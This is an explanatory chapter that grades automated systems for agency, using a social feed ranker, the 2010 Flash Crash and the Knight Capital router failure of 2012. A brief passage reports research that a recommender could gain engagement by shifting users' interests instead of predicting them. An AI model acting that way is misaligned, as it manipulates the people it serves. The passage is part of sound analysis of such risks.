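In one task, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, after taking imprecise measurements of their heights. Suppose random choice gives 15 centimeters, the model's measuring skill would allow 18, and it builds 17. The model gained 2 of the 3 centimeters it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.67. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Those models are now old, but the difference between having an ability and using it still matters, because a system that performs poorly may be making full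 use of limited abilities.

The most recent of these studies, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines a language model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The model had to find its way through grid mazes, some of which had a door that needed a key. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. Someone watching only these moves might conclude that the model had a goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's internal activity and found a rough map of its own position and the exit. They write that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

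Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, because anyone can describe a goal more or less finely. For example, the same play could fit a tennis player's goal of winning or of winning within an hour. This is a strong objection to calling goal-directedness a plain fact about a system, but a weaker one to comparing two feed rankers against the same named target, which is all that grading requires. None of these studies measured a live feed or market, so for now the rougher scale in the table is the practical choice.

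### An ordinary feed ranker, graded

In a ranker like X's, which sorts posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, the system being graded is the ranking program and its automatic retraining. It doesn't include the staff who set the weights or the users who write the posts.

| Trait | Grade | Reason | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Medium | The model learns what predicts a reaction, but people wrote the formula, the filters and the list of reactions | Low if people wrote every rule for judging a post |
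| Directness of impact | High | Nobody approves a feed before the user sees it | Low if an editor approved each feed |
| Goal-directedness | High | The program puts the posts with the highest scores on top, apart from a few fixed rules | Medium if editors' fixed rules decided much of the order |
| Long-term planning | Low | The model scores each post separately and counts only the next reaction | High if training rewarded the results of a long sequence of feeds |

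Human involvement should lower a system's grade for directness only if a person can stop or change an action before it takes effect. A feed's users don't meet this condition. Some of the feed's effects depend on whether they click, but users are the people the feed affects, and they see it only after the program has chosen what to show.

The grade for goal-directedness depends on identifying the right target, which here is the weighted score of the current feed. The grade would be much lower if the target were the user's loyalty over the next year, because the formula has no term for loyalty.

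The formal tests give a less clear answer. The sorting step resembles the thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues consider a borderline case because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room warm" are about equally simple descriptions. The trained model is more like AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Even so, "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of that network than a list of its internal numbers. Similarly, "it looks for posts this user will react to" is a convenient summary of a large model. The intentional stance can therefore suit a system that does no planning.

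The result of the causal test depends on retraining. Suppose users stop replying to angry posts. A ranker that is never retrained would keep the same rule for turning a user's history into a feed, although new entries in the history might change the feed. A retrained ranker would learn a different rule. The unit in the table includes retraining, so it passes the test.

Kenton and colleagues apply this reasoning to the repair described earlier, which rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. If engineers build that model from past clicks, as is common, the data already reflect the influence of earlier recommendations. A change in how people respond to that influence would then change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. On this reading, the system still influences people in a goal-directed way.

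"Low" is the least certain grade in the table. Chan and colleagues note that even a simple predictor can, depending on how it is trained, gain by shifting users' interests instead of predicting them better. To check for this, a grader needs to know how the company chooses between versions of its algorithm. If it keeps whichever version produces the most engagement over several months, the selection process favors long-term effects that no single version planned. Without evidence of such selection, the grade stays low, and harm from an ordinary ranker cannot show that planning is dangerous.

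### Common errors

**It is a mistake to infer agency from the size of the harm.** Someone has made this mistake if the only evidence for their grade is losses or injuries. The same program would have had the same code and training on a quiet day when it hurt nobody, so it should get the same grade. A related mistake is to infer agency only from outward behavior and then use that agency to explain the behavior. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) identifies this circular reasoning in many existing definitions.

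Graders can mistake speed or scale for agency, because much of the evidence involves trades made in milliseconds and platforms with billions of users. To check for this mistake, a grader can imagine the same program running a thousand times slower or serving one person. A market-making program slowed to one price update a minute may still follow exactly the same rule. Speed matters to the grade only when it removes human control. If a supervisor has half a second to approve an order, for example, the approval is only a formality, and the score for directness should rise.

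It is a mistake to credit a program with its owner's goals. People who do this usually quote a company memo as evidence about the software. An investor may sell shares out of fear of a crash, but the algorithm that executes the order follows only its settings, such as a target percentage of market volume. If the investor's motive changed and the settings did not, the program would send the same orders.

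**Treating autonomy as the whole of agency.** Carro and Lagnado use the two terms almost interchangeably in their experiments on blame, because autonomy is the only part of agency that they vary. That is reasonable within their design, but it means their results don't show how planning affects blame. In the scheme used here, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. The factory robot from Chan and colleagues shows the difference between autonomy and agency. A robot that sprays paint all night without an operator gets a medium for directness, because it acts alone but only inside the factory. It gets a low for the other three traits, because it follows a fixed path and would keep spraying even if the car body were missing.

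## Reconstruct a market failure: the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

Several papers on AI risk cite the Flash Crash, but they disagree about what it is an example of. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen minutes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that no economic or company news could explain the pattern.

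The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, released on September 30, 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a web page that collects the official documents, also lists preliminary findings from May 18. It is worth checking whether a writer is citing the preliminary findings or the September ones.

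The times, prices and order sizes in the official staff report come from trading records, but its claims that one event led to another are the staff's inferences, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the suspected cause. A reader can still ask whether each suspected cause came early enough and was large enough to do the damage. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have no access to the specifications of the trading programs that ran that day.

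Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, reprint much of the staff's chronology and support its main points. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent support would be, because the staff had based part of their account of the futures market on an early version of the paper, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

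### The afternoon, minute by minute

Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades electronically in Chicago. Each contract was worth about $55,000.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The staff report does not name the company. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the company was widely thought to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm replied that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the E-mini that day and that it had not intended to disrupt the market.

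The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the staff, the company had sold on this scale once in the previous year. That time, it combined manual orders with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On May 6 the program sold the whole order in about twenty minutes.

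The first buyers included high-frequency traders, other intermediaries and some long-term investors. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between nearly identical assets, also bought E-minis and sold either SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share, or the individual stocks in the index. Their trades spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell 3 percent. High-frequency traders had begun selling the contracts they had just bought, often to one another. The staff calculated that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. The sell program counted all of these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

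By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment, the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when waiting orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

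Many individual shares kept falling. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale once the price drops to a chosen level, led to sales that met few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50, according to Aldrich and colleagues. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

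Accenture shares sold for a cent because of "stub quotes", offers that some market makers kept in the order book at prices so extreme that they never expected anyone to accept them. When the serious offers ran out, exchanges matched incoming orders with the stub quotes. By 3:08, the E-mini was close to its level before the drop and most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

### How a volume target can feed on itself

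The sell program's rule and the hot-potato trading could reinforce each other. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that *V* contracts traded in the last minute, and that *B* contracts would trade each minute if the program did not exist. The program sells 0.09*V* contracts in the next minute. If other traders resell each of them *m* times within that minute, then:

next minute's volume = *B* + 0.09 × (1 + *m*) × *V*

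Volume settles when it stops changing from one minute to the next, at *B* ÷ [1 − 0.09 × (1 + *m*)]. Without any reselling, this is about 1.1*B*, so the program barely affects the pace of trading. If traders resell each contract five times, volume settles at about 2.2*B*. Once *m* exceeds about 10, each minute's volume adds more than its own size to the next, and volume grows until something outside the model stops it.

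The table assumes that 10,000 contracts a minute would trade without the program. The numbers are invented, apart from the 9 percent.

| Minute | Volume with no reselling | Volume if *m* = 5 | Volume if *m* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,900 | 15,400 | 21,700 |
| 2 | 10,981 | 18,316 | 35,389 |
| 3 | 10,988 | 19,891 | 51,405 |
| 4 | 10,989 | 20,741 | 70,144 |
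| 5 | 10,989 | 21,200 | 92,068 |

In all three cases, the program sells 900 contracts in the first minute. In the fifth minute, with its settings unchanged, it sells 989 if there is no reselling, 1,867 if *m* is 5 and 6,313 if *m* is 12.

Real volume rose sharply too. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), a note from the company that runs the E-mini market, shows trading rising from 73,880 contracts per five-minute period to 276,094 around the time of the crash. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9 percent of volume would take about 56 minutes at the lower rate and about 15 minutes at the higher one.

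These figures make the loop plausible, but we can't calculate *m* from them, because frightened investors also trade more, which raises *B*. In the slides for *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, concludes that the jump in volume sped up the sale and "probably" increased its temporary effect on the price. A blog post from the day after the report's release, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), goes further and attributes the crash to the loop.

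We can't determine that from the model because it contains no prices. The price falls when people want to sell more contracts than others are willing to buy and hold, and reselling a contract does not bring in anyone willing to hold it. A price limit would have broken the loop at any volume, but it might have left part of the order unsold.

### Was the sale large enough?

The exchange published its reply to the staff report the next day. CME Group (2010) described the sale as a legitimate hedge and said that its 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day. It also said that the company accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, and that the company did more than half of its selling while the price was recovering.

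The last point agrees with the staff report, which says the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and therefore sold about 40,000 afterwards. Nobody seems to dispute CME Group's figures, although it had an interest in defending its market and its customer. But a share of total volume is a poor measure of selling pressure. If ten firms pass the same contract around, volume rises by ten, but the contract still needs a buyer who will hold it.

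Kirilenko and colleagues provide a better measure. They classed traders as "fundamental" if they had mostly bought or mostly sold by the end of the day. These were probably institutions investing for longer periods. Between 2:32 and the pause, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 in almost the same period, roughly equal to the entire gap. The order was therefore large enough to matter, though the gap might not have vanished without it, since other investors might have sold more.

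The program's share of sales was low in the steepest minutes partly because it based its selling on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9 percent of the old volume is only 4.5 percent of the new.

Kyle and Obizhaeva reach a similar view of the sale's size in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. They measure orders relative to the market's pace and liquidity at the time, and find that the 2010 imbalance was far larger than the orders large institutions routinely carry out. Their method also accounts for crashes that happened before automated trading.

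CME Group's later position is harder to defend. In a statement on the Sarao case, CME Group (2015) said it had concluded, "along with regulators", that the futures market did not cause the crash, but the staff report places the triggering event in the E-mini futures market.

### What the high-frequency traders did

High-frequency traders produced much of the volume, which makes them a plausible cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders behaved differently when the price fell. They used records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, which identified the account on each side.

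The researchers first picked out the intermediaries from more than 15,000 accounts. These accounts bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any time. An account qualified if its position at the close averaged no more than 5 percent of its trading volume over May 3 to 5, and if its holdings swung within a similar limit during the day. The 16 most active intermediaries were labeled "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". Because the classification used only the three days before the crash, an account's trading during the crash could not affect its category.

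Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second, using the price change in that second and in each of the previous 20. They compared the pattern during the fall with the pattern at other times. For High Frequency Traders, only one of the 21 price relationships differed significantly during the fall, and a joint test showed no significant change. The pattern did change for Market Makers.

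The 16 firms never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, on May 6 or on the days before, so they could not have absorbed a 75,000-contract sale for long. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, while the price fell substantially. The Market Makers, by contrast, kept what they had bought until after the pause.

The study therefore doesn't rule out that high-frequency traders made the crash worse. Buying and quickly reselling, which does little damage when long-term buyers are in the market, adds to selling pressure when they aren't. The same firms also tended to trade just ahead of price changes. From May 3 to 5, they did 34 percent of the buying that accepted another trader's standing offer, but 58 percent of it in the last 100 contracts before the best offer moved up, so they tended to take the last contracts at the old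 price. They did much the same on May 6.

These records contain completed trades but not orders that traders canceled or never sent, so they can't be used to tell whether the firms withdrew their offers. Kirilenko and colleagues also make no causal claim from the relationship between holdings and prices, because each affects the other.

The main finding for the question of agency is that the programs traded in the same pattern during the crash as on an ordinary day, though they faced far more selling. If they had found a new and harmful strategy as prices fell, we would expect their trading to look different.

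### Markets that came apart

Arbitrageurs normally keep the E-mini and SPY at matching prices, so someone selling in Chicago is indirectly selling to buyers in New York as well. In a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer another explanation, arguing that this link broke down and left the fund company dependent on buyers in one market. They call their evidence "suggestive".

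In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that at the widest gap, traders were offering the E-mini for more than 1 percent less than others were bidding for SPY. The sell program had followed its instructions, but Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the selling company lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million through poor prices, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the order's value.

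The link between the E-mini and SPY broke too late to have started the crash. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen date the break to about 2:44:27, but the steep fall had begun around 2:41. The break could still have deepened the last minute of the fall. The explanation fits individual shares better, because many of them hit their lows later. Yueshen reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, likewise found that measures of fragmentation helped explain the extreme price moves. But heavy selling could have caused both the divergence and the crash.

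The cables and computers also seem to have kept working. Aldrich and colleagues found that, until the pause, offers for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange responded to price changes in the E-mini within 7 to 8 thousandths of a second, as on the rest of the day. They suggest that arbitrageurs had instead reached their risk limits. An arbitrageur who keeps buying E-minis and selling SPY builds up large positions in both, and eventually the firm that guarantees the trades will not allow more.

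After the pause, the response disappeared until about 2:55. This complicates the exchange's claim that the five seconds let buyers return and restored order. The price did turn at the pause, but the two markets stayed out of step for almost ten minutes. Aldrich and colleagues also found that public reports of SPY trades ran up to 90 seconds late, a delay that began at about the same time as the crash. Traders who noticed the stale prices would have had good reason to withdraw, but the delay may only have been a symptom of heavy trading, and the paper leaves this open.

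### The case against Navinder Sarao

Almost five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it. CFTC (2015) announced charges against him for spoofing, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel before anyone can accept them. Fake sell orders make it look as though many people want to sell. If others lower their prices in response, the spoofer can buy cheaply.

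Sarao used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders, starting three or four price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Sarao turned the program on and off with a mouse click.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), a settlement in which Sarao admitted the CFTC's allegations, provides the details for May 6. The program ran from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time (the order uses Chicago time, an hour earlier). For about the last two hours, its orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all visible offers to sell. When Sarao canceled them at 2:40, they totaled 3,600 contracts, almost as many as all the standing offers to buy. Sarao also entered 135 other large sell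 orders by 2:45 and canceled nearly all of them.

Sarao agreed to give up about $12.9 million in profits and pay a penalty of about $25.7 million. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, in addition to the four months he had already spent in a London jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reported that his role in the crash was still disputed when he was sentenced.

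The consent order is strong evidence of spoofing but weaker evidence about what caused the crash. The court found that Sarao's orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between offers to buy and sell. To link this imbalance to the crash, the order relies on the regulators' preliminary findings of May 2010. It contains no finding that prices would have held up without Sarao. The defense also had no trial at which to test the evidence, and the settlement bars Sarao from publicly denying any of it.

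Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure how much such orders move the price by comparing the balance of offers in each five-second period with the price change in the next, using 34 days from 2010 and 2011. They estimated that adding 2,400 sell contracts where Sarao usually placed them lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much. The estimated effect was statistically significant only when the sample included May 6.

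The court's numbers suggest a larger but still small effect. On average, the E-mini fell by a little more than one price step during the roughly seven minutes that Sarao's program was on. One step is about 2.5 basis points, so the crash was about 200 times larger. The program also stopped a minute before the steep fall began, although the manual orders continued.

An average over many days may not apply to a market that is already short of buyers. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now rule out that some trading programs reacted to distant sell orders and drove other traders away. They still consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find that the fund company's sale, at a time when traders were already nervous, is enough to explain it. They support this with a simulation in which a large sell order sets off a crash without any news. The simulation shows that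 the staff's explanation is possible, but not that it is right.

### Grade the programs and weigh the explanations

The unit to grade in the sell program is the execution software and its settings, excluding the managers who decided to hedge. Most of the evidence about the high-frequency traders comes from how they traded on May 3 to 5.

| Trait | Sell program | High-frequency traders' programs |
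|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: people set the amount and the share of volume, and the program followed a rule | Unknown: the code is not public |
| Directness of impact | High: it sold in an open market without approval for each order | High: they traded too fast for anyone to approve each order |
| Goal-directedness | Medium: the 9 percent target set the pace, but price and cost did not affect it | At least medium: they kept their holdings small and traded ahead of price changes |
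| Long-term planning | Low: each minute's sales depended on the previous minute's volume | Probably low: they held little and traded on price moves seconds away |

The low grade for underspecification is not quite certain, because the program's rules for choosing between two ways of placing sell orders are not public. About half of the orders waited in the order book for a buyer, and the other half traded at once. But the rules only determined how to carry out a sale that people had already specified.

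The instruction is the best explanation for how the crash began. The company's earlier sale is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the company sold at least as many contracts under different instructions and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000. The comparison is imperfect because the market was under unusual strain on May 6 and because the earlier sale included manual trading, which gave people more chances to stop. It therefore supports both the bad-objective explanation and the weak-oversight one.

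The interaction between different traders' orders best explains why the fall became so deep and spread so far. The sell program did not trade Accenture, but some Accenture shares sold for a penny because fast traders passed futures contracts back and forth, arbitrageurs spread the selling to shares, stop-loss orders added to it, and some sell orders were filled at one-cent stub quotes. Critch and Russell's description of the crash as a product of many companies' algorithms is largely right, though it leaves out the initial sell order, which a person set up. Oversight also mattered, since the futures market had an automatic pause but individual shares had no uniform equivalent until regulators added one afterwards.

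Agency explains much less of the crash. The sell program scores high only on directness, the trait that overlaps most with oversight, so the crash is at best evidence about letting software act without approval. It can't show that planning or freedom to choose methods is dangerous, because the program had almost none of either. More agency might even have helped. If the program had been given the goal of getting the best average price and left to choose its method, it might have sold more slowly as the price fell.

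## Separate a software fault from an agentic system: Knight Capital, 2012

The sell program in the Flash Crash followed its instructions. On August 1, 2012, however, a program at Knight Capital, a New Jersey trading firm, made trades that nobody at the firm wanted and lost more than $460 million. The loss began with a software installation mistake, but people cite it as a warning about autonomous systems. The case therefore tests whether a software fault can count as evidence about agency.

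The fullest account of the 2012 software fault is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the October 16, 2013 order that settled the agency's case against the firm. When the fault occurred, Knight did about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and for its customers.

### How the router failed

The program was SMARS, an order router that split "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system into "child" orders.

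The router contained an old function called Power Peg. When Knight still used it, a counter added up the shares Power Peg had traded and stopped it once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, so Power Peg, if run, would no longer stop when the parent order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, so nobody noticed the fault.

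In 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. It wrote new router code that was meant to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A flag is a setting that tells software which code to run. Setting this one to "yes" would activate the new function on a server with the new code, but Power Peg on a server with the old code.

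Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them.

On August 1, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders after the customers' orders had been filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the child orders were for 100 each, a working router would stop after ten were filled, but Power Peg would keep sending more. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

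In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. It made roughly 1,500 trades a second and traded an average of 1.9 million shares for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

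Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. The SEC does not say when this happened or how much it added to the loss.

Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Some traders got worse prices and others got better ones, so part of the damage was a transfer between traders. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) studies a glitch at a high-frequency market-making firm. The abstract does not name the firm, but the description matches Knight. The paper reports that prices moved by about 4 percent in the stocks where the firm built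 up large positions, and took a day to recover. Large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week.

### The missed controls

Knight had several chances to prevent the failure or cut it short:

| When | What could have helped | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retesting Power Peg after moving the counter | Knight had no written procedure that required a retest |
| Late July 2012 | A second technician checking all eight servers | Knight did not require this check for the router |
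| August 1, before the 9:30 a.m. open | 97 automated emails, starting at about 8:01, that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| After the open | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders |
| After the open | The firm's main risk monitor | It showed positions without their limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high |
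| After the open | Disconnecting the router from the market | Staff had no procedure telling them when to do so |

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault was inside the router, and no control compared the orders going in with the orders coming out. A price cap did not apply to these 212 orders because it excluded orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened.

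Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account also collected shares from other sources. Knight had software that automatically shut down certain trading strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it had not given the router a similar control.

The table relies on hindsight. Kitchen Soap (2013), a blog post on learning from failures, points out that a regulator can do its job without a complete picture of an event, because it only has to find a gap between how people were supposed to work and how they did work. An investigation under a rule about controls will also tend to find missing controls. The SEC reasonably judged that a simple double-check "could have" averted the failure, but its order does not explain why the technician missed a server or why each decision seemed sensible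 at the time.

The basic cause seems undisputed, although Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Two days after the failure, Cendrowski (2012) reported in *Why Knight won't be the only one* that the firm's chief executive had blamed "a large bug" in new software.

### The Market Access Rule

US law already required safeguards against this kind of failure under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. One of the SEC's main concerns was "naked" access, in which a broker lets a customer send orders straight to an exchange without checking them first. But the rule also covers a broker's trading for itself.

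The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, describes a hypothetical algorithm that malfunctions and repeats orders at 1,000 a second. If the average order were for 300 shares at $20 each and the firm took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC wrote that controls applied before orders leave the firm could prevent this. Knight's failure came 21 months later and lasted more than twenty times as long as the hypothetical one.

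The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would exceed a preset financial limit and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must also describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Brokers had to meet the first requirements by July 14, 2011 and the rest by November 30, so the whole rule was in force when the router failed.

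The SEC found that Knight had broken all of these requirements. Its controls couldn't stop orders when the firm passed a financial limit, and it had no adequate check for erroneous orders as they left the router. It also lacked sufficient procedures for installing code and responding to an incident. Its written description was incomplete. The chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

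Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes. It fixed the system involved but did not look for similar weaknesses in its other systems.

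Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) said this was the first enforcement action under the market access rule. Firms still break the rule, and FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists missing limits on duplicate and erroneous orders among the findings in its *Market Access Rule* guidance.

### Grade the router

The unit to grade is the router's software as of July 31, excluding the staff who installed it. It helps to grade both the router as Knight designed it and Power Peg without its counter.

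| Trait | Router as designed | Power Peg without its counter |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: people wrote the rules for splitting and sending orders | Low: people wrote these rules too |
| Directness of impact | High: it traded in open markets without approval for each child order | High: nothing about this changed |
| Goal-directedness | Medium: the size of the customer's order told it when to stop | Low: no target guided the orders |
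| Long-term planning | Low: it kept a running total but did not look ahead | Low: it sent each order regardless of how much it had already traded |

The low grades for underspecification are inferred from the SEC's description, which mentions written code but no learning. They also fit what Min and Borch (2022) found about the wider industry in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, which drew on 189 interviews: most trading algorithms still carried out instructions defined by people.

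The fault made the router less agentic. The counter linked each child order to the earlier ones and to what the customer wanted. Without it, the router would have sent the same stream of orders whether the customer needed one more share or none. No plausible goal explains the trades, which served neither Knight nor its customers, whose orders were already complete. The harm came from a loss of goal-directedness, the opposite of what we would expect if goal-directedness were to blame.

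### Does the case support the claim about agency?

Knight Capital's software fault does not count as harm from an agentic system on Chan and colleagues' terms, because they treat agency as distinct from mistakes or bugs. This distinction excludes a case that would seem to help them. They use the word "agency" partly to challenge the idea that developers fully control their software, and they acknowledge that bugs are one way to lose control, as Knight plainly did with its router.

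One possible reply is that the case shows what can happen when a system acts directly and something goes wrong. According to AI and Faith, Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, makes a similar argument, using Knight to illustrate "the risk of using an autonomous system in a high-stakes application", especially when people cannot intervene. The SEC also warned that, without appropriate controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event.

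This reply has a good deal of force. If a person had approved every child order, someone would probably have asked why a customer who wanted 1,000 shares was about to receive several thousand. Speed also leaves people little time to recover from a mistake. Knight's unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of $148 million a minute. At that pace, the position would have depended on how soon the router stopped:

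| Time until the router stops | Unwanted position |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million |
| 30 minutes | $4.4 billion |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion |

The real pace was probably uneven, because the fault began on one server and later spread. The 30-minute row comes from Min and Borch's study of Tyler Capital, a London trading firm that took unusual care over safety. The firm lost its fast connection for monitoring trades when a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables. Within 30 minutes, staff followed a written procedure, switched to a slower monitoring tool, decided it was not good enough and used the kill switch. The firm's trading system was still working, and Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. Even so, a careful team can be far too slow for a system that builds up millions of dollars in positions every second.

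But directness alone did not cause the loss. On the morning of August 1, all eight servers could trade without approval, and the seven with the new code handled their orders correctly. When staff removed that code, those seven began to fail too. This is close to a controlled experiment, because the code changed while directness stayed the same.

Knight could have prevented most of the loss without fixing the bug or making the router less direct in placing individual orders. At the average pace, the position would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second, so a limit that automatically blocked further orders would have worked faster than any person. A limit that low might have interrupted normal trading, but one of $200 million would still have stopped the router in under a minute and a half.

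Weak oversight therefore explains the size of the loss better than agency does, and the bug explains how it began. Interaction with other firms' programs mattered less than in the Flash Crash, because Knight's router produced the runaway orders by itself. A bad objective doesn't explain the loss, since filling customers' orders was a reasonable goal and the faulty code was not optimizing for it.

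The Knight case supports a narrower version of the defender's reply, which is that software that acts without approval needs automatic limits because a small error can become very expensive before anyone understands it. This is a good reason for caution about directness, but it applies to simple programs as much as to agentic ones. A broader claim about agency would need evidence that faults are more common or harder to find in systems that plan or choose their own methods. That may be true, but the Knight case isn't evidence for it, because the router followed rules that people had written and could read. Even with those rules, Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it.

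## Establish the harm: experiments that switch the feed ranker off or on

Knight Capital's loss is undisputed. Trading records show who bought what and at what price, so investigators could start by looking for the cause. Researchers studying a feed first have to show that the ranker caused harm before they can ask whether agency or a bad objective explains it. Someone who reads social media every day and grows angrier at the other party may be reacting to the ranker, to television or to an election campaign.

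### Why correlations and leaked documents fall short

People who choose different feeds also differ in other ways. In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that 63 percent of chronological-feed users had a college education, compared with 56 percent of ranked-feed users. Chronological-feed users were also slightly older, and more of them came to X for serious news. If the two groups had different politics, the feed might not be the cause. Researchers can adjust for age and other traits they have measured, but not for unmeasured ones such as a desire for control.

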